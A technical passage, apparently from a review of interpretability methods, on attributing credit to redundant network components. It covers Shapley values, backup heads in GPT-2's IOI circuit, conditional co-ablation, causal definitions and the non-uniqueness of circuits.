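b's share in OR = 1 − (1 − q) = q.

The shares in the ADD network stay at ½ and ½ because it has no AND part. A value of q between 0 and 1 can be read as the probability that a is added last. Under the Shapley value, all orders are equally likely, so q is ½.

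No output of the network depends on q, so choosing ½ is a normalisation, like setting the first weight to 1 in Lewbel's example. This choice is harmless when splitting a reward between two parties with equal claims, but it can mislead someone who uses the number to decide which component performed the task. The symmetry axiom compares only effects on the output, and two components with identical effects can still do different things inside the network.

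### Saturation and backup

For example, two networks can produce the OR table in different ways. In the saturation network, components a and b each write 1, and the output is their sum, capped at 1. In the backup network, the output is also their sum, but b is in a later layer and writes 1 only if a's signal is missing.

| Measurement | Saturation | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs for neither, a, b and both, with b free to react | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
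| What b writes in the intact run | 1 | 0 |
| Output without a, with b frozen at its intact value | 1 | 0 |
| Outputs for neither, a, b and both, with intact values frozen | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| Shapley values of a and b from the frozen runs | ½ and ½ | 1 and 0 |

Even the full set of joint ablations in the first row does not show which component produced the output, as in the toy network from the background section. Any score computed from these outputs, symmetric or not, is therefore the same for both networks. The measurements in the next two rows do distinguish the networks, and either takes far less computation than Shapley values for a large network.

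In the backup network, the extra measurements show that component a alone produced the output. In the saturation network, they show that both components wrote the same amount and that either amount was enough by itself, so how to divide the credit is still a matter of convention.

The frozen shares are not always the better ones to report. In the backup network, they assign b zero credit, but eliminating the behaviour requires removing both a and b. The recomputed outputs are the relevant evidence for someone who wants to do that.

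### Ranges of marginal contributions

Instead of choosing one weighting, an analyst can report what holds under all reasonable weightings. The amount that a component adds to a particular group is its marginal contribution to that group. Gevaert and Saeys describe a classification by the game theorist Robert Weber, in which a "probabilistic value" is any weighted average of marginal contributions, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. A score has this form if it satisfies three conditions:

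- It is linear.
- If a component always adds the same amount, its score is that amount.
- If adding components never lowers the output, no score is negative.

Every such score is an average of the component's marginal contributions, so it lies between the smallest and largest of them. In the OR network, component a adds 1 to the empty group and 0 to b, so a method can give it any score from 0 to 1. In the AND network, it adds 0 and 1, so the range is the same. In the ADD network, it adds ½ both times, so all reasonable methods give it a score of ½.

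Common methods can give the same component very different amounts of credit. If any one of three components is enough, each adds 1 to the empty group and 0 to every other group. A component therefore scores 1 when tested alone and 0 when removed from the full set. Its Shapley value is ⅓, because it comes first in a third of the possible orders. Its Banzhaf value, which weights all groups equally, is ¼, because only one of the four possible groups of the other two components is empty.

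More data would not narrow the range [0, 1] for the OR network, because the range contains the answers to different questions. A set-identified quantity, such as the clothing share in Lewbel's survey, instead has one true value that better data could reveal. If the shares have to add up to the total, the share given to one component also limits what the others can receive. In the OR network, a and b can't then both receive 1, though either could.

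A range that excludes zero supports a strong claim, because the component's contribution has the same sign under every weighting. A range that includes zero is less informative. For example, OR and AND have the same range, although only OR is redundant. To distinguish them, the analyst has to report where in the range the component's gain on its own lies.

### Uniqueness, redundancy and synergy

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, propose a summary that does this. They define a component's gain in a given context as the reduction in the model's loss when the component joins the components already present. From all its gains they compute

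U = smallest gain

R = gain alone − smallest gain

S = largest gain − gain alone.

The letters stand for uniqueness, redundancy and synergy, and the three add up to the largest gain. U is what the component adds in its least favourable context, R is how far other components can reduce its gain, and S is how far they can increase it. Applied to the outputs in the two-component table, the definitions give these values for both a and b:

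| Network | U | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ADD | ½ | 0 | 0 |

So the profile distinguishes three networks that the Shapley value treats alike. Aghilar and colleagues' main theorem instead concerns methods that assign one signed number to each pair of components. A positive number is supposed to indicate synergy and a negative number redundancy, as with the interaction in the table of summaries for *a*.

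The theorem concerns three random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The correct answer is their parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. A model that computes parity perfectly needs all three bits. If any are replaced with random bits, the model is right half of the time and its average squared error is ½. Adding the first two bits therefore leaves the error at ½, and adding the third reduces it to 0. Each bit has U = 0, R = 0 and S = ½.

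Some pairwise scores, including Shapley–Taylor, give every pair 0, since no two bits carry any information without the third. Others, such as the Shapley interaction index, spread the three-way effect over the pairs. This index averages a pair's interaction over contexts. The interaction is 0 when the third bit is absent and the correct answer minus ½ when it is present, so the average is +¼ if the answer is 1 and −¼ if it is 0. The negative sign does not indicate redundancy, because the bits never substitute for each other.

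Aghilar and colleagues claim the theorem only for this example, and it applies only to scores that consider interactions no larger than pairs. A score of zero for each pair is arguably correct here, and an analyst who also computed the interaction of all three bits would find the missing effect.

The U, R and S profile doesn't reveal how many partners a component needs. If the answer were the parity of only two bits, each bit would still have the profile (0, 0, ½). The profile can also hide redundancy. In the two four-component networks above, every component adds 0 alone, 0 at worst and 1 at best, so all eight profiles are (0, 0, 1). This suggests pure synergy, even though each network contains a complete spare circuit. R doesn't detect the spare because it measures how far a component's gain can fall below what it adds alone, which is already zero here.

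Scoring pairs of components separately solves this problem. Aghilar and colleagues compute the interaction between two components in every context. They record the largest positive value as synergy and the magnitude of the most negative value as redundancy. In the first four-component network, a and b have synergy 1 and redundancy 0, while a and c have synergy 0 and redundancy 1. In the second network, the two pairs swap values.

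### Ten heads of the IOI circuit

Aghilar and colleagues applied the method to ten heads of GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. For each of the 1,024 subsets of these heads, they kept the heads in the subset, mean-ablated the others and measured the average logit difference. They repeated this with five sets of 30 prompts. The table gives each head's gains in logits, averaged over the sets.

| Head | Role | Smallest gain (U) | Gain alone | Largest gain |
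|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | Name mover | −1.21 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.27 | −0.05 | 0.53 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.25 | −0.24 | 0.78 |
| 4.11 | Detects repetition | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0.44 |
| 3.0 | Detects repetition | 0.16 | 0.32 | 1.12 |
| 5.5 | Detects repetition | 0.22 | 0.37 | 1.51 |
| 7.3 | S-inhibition | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | 0.37 | 0.46 | 1.13 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.32 | 0.47 | 1.82 |
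| 8.10 | S-inhibition | 0.27 | 0.42 | 1.27 |

For six of the ten heads, the gain is positive in all 512 contexts that the other nine heads can form, so these six receive positive credit under any weighting. The other four have gains whose ranges include zero, and they include all three name movers, the best-known heads in the circuit. Whether a name mover gets positive or negative credit can therefore depend on the weighting, even though it promotes the right name in the intact model.

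Name movers probably have low gains when restored alone because the S-inhibition heads that normally steer them are missing. Aghilar and colleagues conclude that activation patching hardly detects heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11. This is true when patching restores one head while the other nine stay ablated, but Wang and colleagues readily found 9.9 and 10.0 by patching the intact model.

Head 9.6 has the largest redundancy score of the ten heads, R = 1.37. A perfect substitute could account for only 0.15 of that score, by reducing the head's gain from 0.15 to 0. The remaining 1.21 comes from a context in which restoring the head makes the model's answer worse, which is interference rather than redundancy. Aghilar and colleagues consider the negative U consistent with the head being a backup or negative name mover, but Wang and colleagues list it as one of the three main name movers.

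The scores for pairs are easier to interpret. Head 5.5 and the S-inhibition heads have an average synergy of 0.383 and almost no redundancy, as expected if the S-inhibition heads use the repetition signal that 5.5 helps produce. Heads 3.0 and 5.5, which both detect the repeated name, have a redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy. The scores for the name movers are less clear, because the paper describes pairs of these heads as mostly redundant but reports a higher average for synergy (0.272) than for redundancy (0.165).

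When Aghilar and colleagues extended the analysis to 26 heads, including a fourth name mover, redundancy slightly exceeded synergy (0.236 to 0.203), reversing the ten-head result. The gain from head 8.6 alone fell from 0.47 to 0.02, because "alone" now meant without 25 other heads instead of nine. As with Shapley values for input features, the result depends on which parts the analyst lists as players. In the ten-head version, the backup name movers were not players, so they stayed intact and could compensate in every run.

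The larger analysis also has a sampling problem. An analyst can search every combination of ten heads, but 26 heads have about 67 million combinations. An analyst who samples them may miss the worst context and so overestimate U. A small positive U, such as the 0.016 for head 8.6 in the 26-head analysis, is therefore weak evidence that the head always helps.

### Fair division and redundancy

Critics of the Shapley value object that it hides redundancy. Lei You (2026) argues this in *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* about whole models that a company runs side by side. Suppose two models give identical answers, and a system scores 1 if it includes at least one of them and 0 otherwise. In this OR game, each model has a Shapley value of ½. The paper defines a model's uniqueness as the average distance between its responses and the closest weighted average of the other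 models' responses. Each of the two models has a uniqueness of zero because the other reproduces it exactly, so a positive Shapley value doesn't show that a model is irreplaceable.

A simulation with a dominant model, its clone and a niche specialist also produced the opposite error. The clone had a high Shapley value despite being redundant, and the specialist had a low one although no mixture of the others could replicate it. Lei You concludes that Shapley values are suited to sharing rewards, as Shapley intended, but not to detecting redundancy.

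The example with two copies can also support using the Shapley value. Single ablation gives both copies a score of zero, the same as components that do nothing, whereas the Shapley value splits the credit equally between them. Uniqueness has the same weakness as single ablation, since an operator who deleted every model with a uniqueness of zero would delete both copies and lose everything. The equal split also makes sense for the Shapley value's original purpose. If two suppliers could each have met an order and both did, it is reasonable to pay each of them half.

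Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) show in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that, for some classifiers, Shapley values rank input features that are provably irrelevant to a prediction above features that are provably relevant. Their proof doesn't establish how often this happens, but it does show that a Shapley ranking cannot guarantee relevance.

Shapley values have helped find components that matter, such as Ghorbani and Zou's 30 filters. Low values are harder to interpret. If ten components are perfect substitutes and any one of them is enough to produce an output of 1, each receives a value of 0.1. A component that always adds 0.1 to the output receives the same value. Ranking components by Shapley value can therefore make the ten substitutes look minor, even though each could perform the task alone.

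The language model Mixtral 8x7B has 32 layers, each with eight "experts", parallel blocks among which a routing network divides the tokens. Dixit and colleagues scored all 256 experts on arithmetic, then removed some and tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which it normally scores about 65%. Removing the 40 highest-scoring experts reduced accuracy to zero, while removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts reduced it by only 14%, about as much as removing a single high-scoring expert.

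Dixit and colleagues suggest that redundancy among the low-scoring experts may explain the modest loss, but the loss would also be modest if those experts contributed little to arithmetic. The Shapley values cannot distinguish these explanations, because low scores are expected under both. An analyst could remove suspected substitutes together and compare the resulting loss with the sum of the losses from removing each one alone. The joint loss should roughly equal that sum if the experts contribute independently, and be much larger if they are substitutes.

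## Finding backups that single ablations miss

An analyst can remove suspected substitutes together, but first needs a reason to suspect those particular components. Single ablations are little help because each substitute's individual effect looks small. Mueller traces the problem to the reasoning behind ablation, which lawyers and philosophers call the but-for test: C caused E if E would not have happened but for C.

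Single ablations have trouble with both preemption and overdetermination, but preemption is easier to handle. Once ablation has found the main component, the analyst can keep it ablated and look for components that now matter. In overdetermination, ablating any one cause has no effect, so the analyst has no component to start from. Mueller concludes that analysts may have to search over sets of components, and suggests a greedy search, which builds up a set one component at a time. But a greedy search has the same problem at its first step, where two perfect substitutes both score zero.

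Mueller argues that networks may encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, so the few components a fast search misses would be missed systematically, hiding those behaviours in particular. An explanation can also include more than one cause. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a beaver that builds dams both because it hears running water and because it imitates other beavers, where the correct explanation includes both causes.

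Single ablations can also miss a cause that has no backup, because a component can strongly affect a later component without changing the output. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, yet the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Mueller re-examined a circuit that the small language model Pythia-70M uses to continue numbered lists, in which one feature had no visible inputs. Measuring effects on that feature instead of on the output revealed a chain from features for single numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. Measuring effects on later components as well as the output can also expose a backup, if the backup's activity changes when the main component is ablated.

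### Six neurons in Llama

Mueller remarked in 2024 that nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The closest evidence since then comes from Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They used gradients to find the most influential neurons in Llama-3.1-8B on each of ten million prompts, then grouped neurons that repeatedly appeared together. This gave them candidate sets without searching all combinations.

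One group has six neurons, in six layers between layers 2 and 14, and after "an" it promotes words that begin with a vowel. Shilov and colleagues measured its effect with the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Setting all six neurons to zero in the otherwise intact model gave a median divergence of 4.99. They then tested all 64 subsets of the group on 100 prompts, with nearly all the other MLP neurons in those six layers switched off.

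| Neurons of the group left in place | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing any one of the six neurons makes little difference, although the layer-14 neuron alone can produce most of the effect. Shilov and colleagues call this pattern "redundant voting". The neurons also seem to contribute simultaneously. The other five are in earlier layers, so removing the layer-14 neuron cannot change their outputs.

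This falls slightly short of a textbook case of redundancy because neither the layer-14 neuron nor the pair in layers 5 and 12 fully restores the prediction, and the subset tests did not use an intact model. Not every group is like this one. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

Removing components together can also do less damage than the sum of their single removals. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) studied the components that make language models express too much confidence. Ablating the top ten together had a much larger effect than ablating any one of them, but a clearly smaller effect than the sum of the ten single effects. Substitutes would produce the opposite, a joint effect larger than the sum. We would expect a joint effect below the sum if, for example, the components formed a chain, since breaking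 any link disables the rest.

### But-for tests under a contingency

*Causes and Explanations*, by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, proposes a general remedy for the but-for test. An event can count as a cause even if the outcome doesn't depend on it in the actual situation, as long as the outcome would depend on it when the analyst holds certain other variables at chosen values, which is called a contingency. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, it breaks whether or not Suzy throws. If Billy is held to not throwing, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws, so her throw counts as a cause. Billy's throw counts as one for the same reason.

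The choice of contingencies needs limits. If the analyst may remove anything, an idle backup also passes the test, because it matters once the main component is gone. Halpern tightened the rule in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015). Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, restates the new version. A set of variables X is a cause of an outcome if

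- the outcome happened;
- changing X prevents the outcome, possibly while some other variables stay at the values they actually had;
- no smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

This definition separates the saturation and backup networks of the previous section. In the saturation network, a and b each write enough to produce the output, so the analyst has to change both to prevent it, and together they form one cause. In the backup network, b writes nothing in the actual run. If the analyst holds b at nothing and removes a, the output disappears, so a alone is the cause. Holding b at its actual value is the same operation as freezing later components to measure a direct effect.

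The definition gives odd results when causes are unequal. In Dyrkolbotn's example, Bob dies if he receives at least one full dose of poison. Jane gives him half a dose and Julie gives him a full one. If Julie's alternative was to give nothing, her dose is a cause by itself, because without it Bob would have received only half a dose and lived. Jane's dose is then not part of any cause. If instead Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, Bob still dies if either woman alone acts differently, but lives if both do. Jane's dose is now part of the cause, even though only Julie's alternative has changed.

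Ablation has the same difficulty, because the replacement value plays the role of the alternative. Suppose component a writes 1, component b writes 0.5, and a behaviour needs a total of at least 1. If the analyst sets removed components to zero, a is the whole cause. If the analyst instead replaces them with their averages, 0.5 for a and 0 for b, the behaviour survives either removal and fails only when both are removed, so b is also part of the cause.

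Dyrkolbotn proposes a "principle of presumption" for such cases, which treats a possible cause as preempted only if independent evidence shows that something blocked it. For a network, this evidence could be a record of the component's output in the intact run.

Even with clear definitions, there are far too many contingencies to try them all. Researchers mostly use two, one with everything else intact and one with everything else corrupted.

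### Noising and denoising

In noising, the analyst runs the model on a normal prompt and replaces one activation with its value from a corrupted prompt, such as an IOI sentence with one of the names changed. In denoising, the analyst runs the model on the corrupted prompt and restores one activation from the normal run. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) work out which structures each method can find. They treat a circuit as a combination of three kinds of gate, each with several edges leading into one receiving component. An AND gate needs all its edges, an OR gate needs at least one, and an ADDER gate sums its inputs.

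Noising one edge of an OR gate doesn't change the output, because another edge still carries the signal. Denoising one edge of an AND gate doesn't change it either, because the other edges are still corrupted. Noising or denoising one edge of an ADDER gate visibly changes the output.

The edges a search reports also depend on its method. ACDC never puts back an edge it has removed. At an OR gate with two edges, it removes the first because doing so has no effect, then keeps the second because it has become essential. The order of the search therefore determines which edge it reports. Edge Pruning, which learns a weight for every edge that ranges from dropping it to keeping it, also keeps one, and its random starting values determine which. Edge attribution patching (EAP) finds neither, because it uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect with all the others in place.

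| Gate | Noising with ACDC or Edge Pruning | Noising with EAP | Denoising with ACDC or Edge Pruning | Denoising with EAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | All edges | All edges | One edge | None |
| OR | One edge | None | All edges | All edges |
| ADDER | All edges | All edges | All edges | All edges |

Chen and colleagues confirmed these predictions on a toy transformer with two heads. A circuit can therefore be faithful, meaning that it reproduces the behaviour by itself, with only one edge from each OR gate. It needs every edge of those gates to be complete, meaning that it leaves out nothing that can sustain the behaviour. Most circuit searches use noising and reward small circuits, which favours discarding the spare edges.

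Chen and colleagues propose running both the noising and denoising searches and combining the results. Edges that only noising finds belong to AND gates, edges that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and edges that both find belong to ADDER gates. These labels make sense only if the two searches return circuits of similar size. If the noising circuit is much larger, for instance, it contains ADDER edges that the denoising circuit lacks, and the method mislabels them as AND.

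The combined method was tested on GPT-2 small with three search algorithms and three tasks: IOI, comparing years, and grammatical agreement. For circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges, removing the combined circuit did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size, as expected if the combined circuit had captured more of the alternatives. The gap was largest for EAP.

The combined circuits also varied less between runs. Chen and colleagues generated 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, pairs of noising circuits disagreed on more edges than pairs of combined circuits, by an average of 21.8 edges with ACDC, 4.7 with EAP and 89.6 with Edge Pruning.

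The gates were also consistent with what Wang and colleagues had found about the IOI circuit. OR gates almost always joined edges from heads with the same function, such as several S-inhibition heads feeding one backup name mover, while AND gates usually joined edges from heads with different functions. The three main name movers fed the output through an ADDER gate, which fits the view that each makes a partial contribution.

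Chen and colleagues admit that the practical benefit is hard to demonstrate. The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits, except with EAP, where they were clearly better. Their analysis also assumes that each gate feeds the output directly. This assumption fails for the network in the previous section that worked if a and b were both present or if c and d were. Removing any one of these components has no effect because the other pair remains, and restoring any one in a corrupted run has no effect because its partner is missing.

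Denoising also misses backups that are idle in the normal run. It restores a component's activation from that run, so restoring an idle backup's activation doesn't recover the behavior. To find such a backup, the analyst has to remove the main component and leave the backup free to respond.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues use exactly this contingency in conditional co-ablation, or CoAx. The analyst supplies a primary set S, such as the three main name movers. CoAx then measures the effect of ablating every other component u twice, once with S present and once with S removed:

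effect(u) = logits(intact) − logits(u removed)

effect(u | S) = logits(S removed) − logits(S and u removed)

score(u) = size(effect(u | S)) − size(effect(u)).

A backup should have a small effect in the first measurement and a large one in the second. An irrelevant component has little effect in either, and a component scores zero if it is equally important in both.

Each effect is a list of changes v, one for every token in the vocabulary. Its size is the variance of these changes, weighted by the intact model's probabilities p and averaged over prompts:

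size(v) = average of Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)², where v̄ = Σ pᵢ vᵢ.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, each with probability ½. Raising one logit by 1 and lowering the other by 1 is a change of size 1. Raising both by 1 is a change of size 0, as it should be, because the probabilities stay the same. The formula uses the whole distribution, so the analyst doesn't need to know the correct answer.

Proposition 1 in the paper explains why the second measurement is necessary. Gong and colleagues construct a model with a backup b and an irrelevant component n, both with activation 1, and let

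logits = base + [q + (1 − q)·b]·w,

where q is 1 if the primary set is present and 0 if it isn't, and w is the change in logits that produces the behaviour. The component n doesn't appear in the formula. With q = 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is, so ablating b has no effect and the gradient with respect to b is zero. Activation, gradient and ablation effect are therefore the same for b and n. With q = 0, the bracket equals b, and ablating b removes w entirely, while ablating n still does nothing.

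The proof covers only records of each component by itself, so it might still be possible to tell b and n apart from the weights or from how components vary together. Such information helps on the IOI circuit. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by how closely their output sizes rise and fall with those of the name movers in the intact model. Over the whole ranking, this simple correlation separates the documented backups from other heads almost as well as CoAx does.

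Proposition 2 describes what the change in effect adds up. The interaction of two components is here their joint effect minus their two single effects, and an interaction of three or more is whatever remains after subtracting all single effects and smaller interactions. The effect of removing any set is then the sum of all single effects and interactions within it. To get effect(u | S), one subtracts the effect of removing S from the effect of removing S and u together. Every term without u occurs in both sums and cancels. What remains is effect(u) plus all interactions between u and members of S, so that

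effect(u | S) − effect(u) = the sum of all interactions between u and S.

If S has three heads, this sum has seven interactions: three pairs, three triples and one quadruple. CoAx measures only their total, so it doesn't show which member of S a backup replaces, and interactions with opposite signs can cancel.

### Results on the IOI circuit

Gong and colleagues took the three main name movers as S and tested whether CoAx ranked the eight documented backups above the other 133 heads. Removing the name movers lowered the margin between the right and the wrong name only from 2.57 to 2.29. The next table compares the loss from each joint removal with the sum of the losses from single ablations.

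| Heads removed | Sum of single losses | Joint loss | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.8 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.9 |

Removing either group alone reveals no redundancy, because the redundancy is between the groups. An analyst who tested only heads of one kind together would miss it. Even with all eleven heads removed, about half of the margin remains, so something besides the documented backups must also support it.

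Gong and colleagues scored the rankings by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head that isn't a backup. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect after removing S, without subtracting the intact effect | 0.758 |
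| CoAx | 0.941 |

The subtraction accounts for most of the gain. Taking the same difference between two gradient scores gave an AUC of 0.938, so comparing the two states matters more than how the effect is measured. The AUC makes the ranking look more accurate than it is, because only four of the top eight heads are documented backups and two of the eight documented backups are not in the top 20.

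Removing three other heads of similar importance did not produce a similar ranking. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in the damage they did, the overall change in the output, and depth. With these sets as S, the AUC averaged about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. Rescaling by the normalisation layers does not explain the result either, because freezing the normalisation raised the AUC to 0.983.

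A more serious worry is circularity, because Wang and colleagues found the backups by knocking out the name movers, which gives an advantage to a method that does the same. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set using only the intact model. They looked for heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little. They found five, three of which were documented backups. CoAx ranked these five with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

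They also tested whether the heads that CoAx selects carry out the repair. After removing the name movers, they froze CoAx's top eight heads at their outputs from the intact model so they couldn't respond. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the documented backups and 0.27 for random heads. However, a large fall doesn't prove that the selection is good. Freezing eight heads chosen by correlation with the name movers produced a fall of 1.97, but removing CoAx's eight was more like removing the documented backups.

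A complete circuit should respond to the loss of the name movers as the full model does, so the final test compared their responses. Adding CoAx's top eight heads to a circuit without backups reduced the difference from 0.47 to 0.24. Ranking heads only by their effect after the removal did better, at 0.18, but was much worse at finding the documented backups. Matching the full model's response is therefore weak evidence that a circuit contains the right heads.

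### Other circuits and models

No other model has a documented list of backups, so tests elsewhere are less direct. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues also removed four kinds of head, using three prompt formats for each. They then froze each remaining head to measure how much repair it carried out. CoAx scores correlated positively with repair in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12, so the scores are a weak guide to how much each head repairs.

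The remaining tests used eight models from six families, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model had to continue a repeated random sequence. The primary set was the model's four strongest induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Gong and colleagues removed these four heads along with the ten that CoAx ranked highest, and compared the damage with that from removing the same four along with ten random heads. Removing the heads CoAx ranked highest did more damage in all eight models, from 1.9 times as much in Pythia-160M to 22.5 times as much in Qwen.

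Random heads are an easy baseline to beat, however. The average ratio over model families was 6.70 for CoAx and 6.86 for the best gradient method in the intact model. In Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary single ablation identified a more damaging set of heads than CoAx did. These findings are consistent with the IOI result, because ablating a set of heads can do great damage even if none of them are backups. But CoAx has so far shown a clear advantage over intact-model methods only in the IOI circuit.

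### The cost of joint search

CoAx works only if the analyst already has a primary set, and Gong and colleagues leave finding one to others. The set doesn't need to be complete, since one name mover was enough for an AUC of 0.94, but it should exclude heads from outside the circuit. Adding four such heads to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.74.

Without a primary set, the direct alternative is to ablate every combination of heads. Gong and colleagues ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in turn, on 48 prompts, in 2.9 seconds on a single GPU. At that speed, larger sets would take roughly the following times.

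| Heads removed at once | Number of sets | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,296 | 3.5 minutes |
| 3 | 487,344 | 2.7 hours |
| 4 | 17,178,876 | 4 days |
| 11 | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 6 million years |

Searching all pairs and triples is practical for a model this small, and might be enough to find a first set. When Gong and colleagues counted only the pairwise interactions between candidates and name movers, the AUC was still 0.927, so most of the signal in this circuit is in pairs. But if three components are perfect substitutes, a search of pairs can miss them entirely, because one of them always remains. In general, a search of sets up to size k can't rule out redundancy among more than k components.

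The compute needed also rises steeply with the size of the model. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, and at the speed Gong and colleagues report for this model, testing all pairs would take about a day and all triples about a year. The same model has over 14,000 neurons in each layer, so for neurons the analyst needs a shortlist, such as the groups that Shilov and colleagues obtained from gradients. A shortlist makes the search feasible, but a negative result then applies only to the sets on the list.

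### Dormant or already active

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as components that stay inactive until the name movers fail. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating heads were already active and opposing the name movers' signal, and that ablation only releases them. The two papers use different interventions, but the first paper's measurements are relevant to the second paper's claim.

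Gong and colleagues reduced the output of the name movers in steps of a quarter and measured how much the margin fell when they also ablated a documented backup. The average loss per backup rose from 0.047 with the name movers intact to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and finally 0.104 with them fully removed. The increases are almost equal, with no threshold at which the backups switch on, which fits the gradual response that the dose law predicts.

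The direct contributions to the margin also show that the backups weren't idle.

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

In the intact model, the eight backups together already supported the right name. They opposed the name movers only in that they contributed less when the name movers contributed more. The other 133 heads had a net effect against the right name, and their contribution changed by 1.16, slightly more than the backups' 1.11. Part of that 1.16 probably comes from head 10.7, which lowers the right answer's logit and had by far the steepest negative slope in Ahmad and colleagues' tests. So the IOI circuit seems to contain both weak supporting heads that become stronger and opposing heads that become weaker.

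CoAx is designed to find only the supporters. Suppose an opponent lowers the right logit by 2 in the intact model and by 1 after the removal. Its squared effect falls to a quarter, so its score is negative. It ranks below a component that does nothing, even though its weaker opposition helped to preserve the behaviour. An analyst who wants to account for all the repair should therefore look at both ends of the ranking.

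A description of the intact model depends on whether a backup was idle or active. Mueller classified the backup name movers as a case of preemption, which implies that the name movers kept them from contributing. On Dyrkolbotn's principle, that claim needs independent evidence, but the direct contributions suggest that the name movers kept the backups' contribution small without blocking it. A description of IOI in the intact model should therefore include the backups as minor contributors.

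## Testing whether a circuit is the only one

Adding backups to a circuit makes it more complete, but a different set of edges might reproduce the behaviour just as well. Papers often refer to "the" circuit for a task, which implies there is only one. Researchers have tested this assumption by listing every explanation of some very small networks and by searching language models for circuits that overlap as little as possible.

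### Every explanation of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the usual criteria for a good explanation ever rule out all but one. It defines an explanation as an algorithm together with the place in the network where it runs, and researchers can look for either part first. In the "where-then-what" strategy, they find a circuit that reproduces the network's outputs, then work out what its neurons compute. In the "what-then-where" strategy, they start with a candidate algorithm, then search for neurons whose activity follows its steps.

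The main example is a network trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR computes the OR and the AND of the inputs and returns 1 if OR is 1 and AND is 0. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is 1, and returns 1 if either holds. The network was small enough, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, that Méloux and colleagues could test every possible circuit by deleting everything outside it. They called a circuit perfect if it gave the right output on all the validation data.

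To interpret a perfect circuit, they assigned a logic gate to each neuron by choosing which activations count as 0 and which as 1. Suppose that, for inputs x and y, two neurons have these activations:

| x, y | First neuron: 2x + y | Second neuron: x + 2y |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 3 | 3 |

Both neurons compute OR if activations above 0 count as 1, and AND if only activations above 2 do. One analyst can therefore report that the first neuron computes OR and the second AND, while another reports the reverse, and both can describe the output as "OR but not AND".

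The what-then-where strategy relies on activation patching. Suppose the candidate algorithm has a step that computes OR. The analyst copies the matching neurons' activations from a run where OR was 1 into a run where it was 0. The network's output should then change exactly as the algorithm's output would if its OR step were set to 1. A match between algorithm and neurons is perfect if it passes every such test.

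| Question | Result for one XOR network |
|---|---|
| Which circuits reproduce the outputs? | 85 perfect circuits |
| What does a given circuit compute? | 535.8 valid readings per circuit, on average |
| Which algorithm does the network follow? | Both of the two candidates tested |
| Where does the algorithm run? | 159 perfect matches for the two candidates together |

So neither strategy gave a unique answer at either stage, and the same was true of almost all the other networks Méloux and colleagues trained. As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match.

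These counts don't measure how many substantially different mechanisms a network has. A perfect circuit stays perfect if you add an edge that does nothing, so some of the 85 may differ only trivially. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the added random noise, so a circuit has few chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates.

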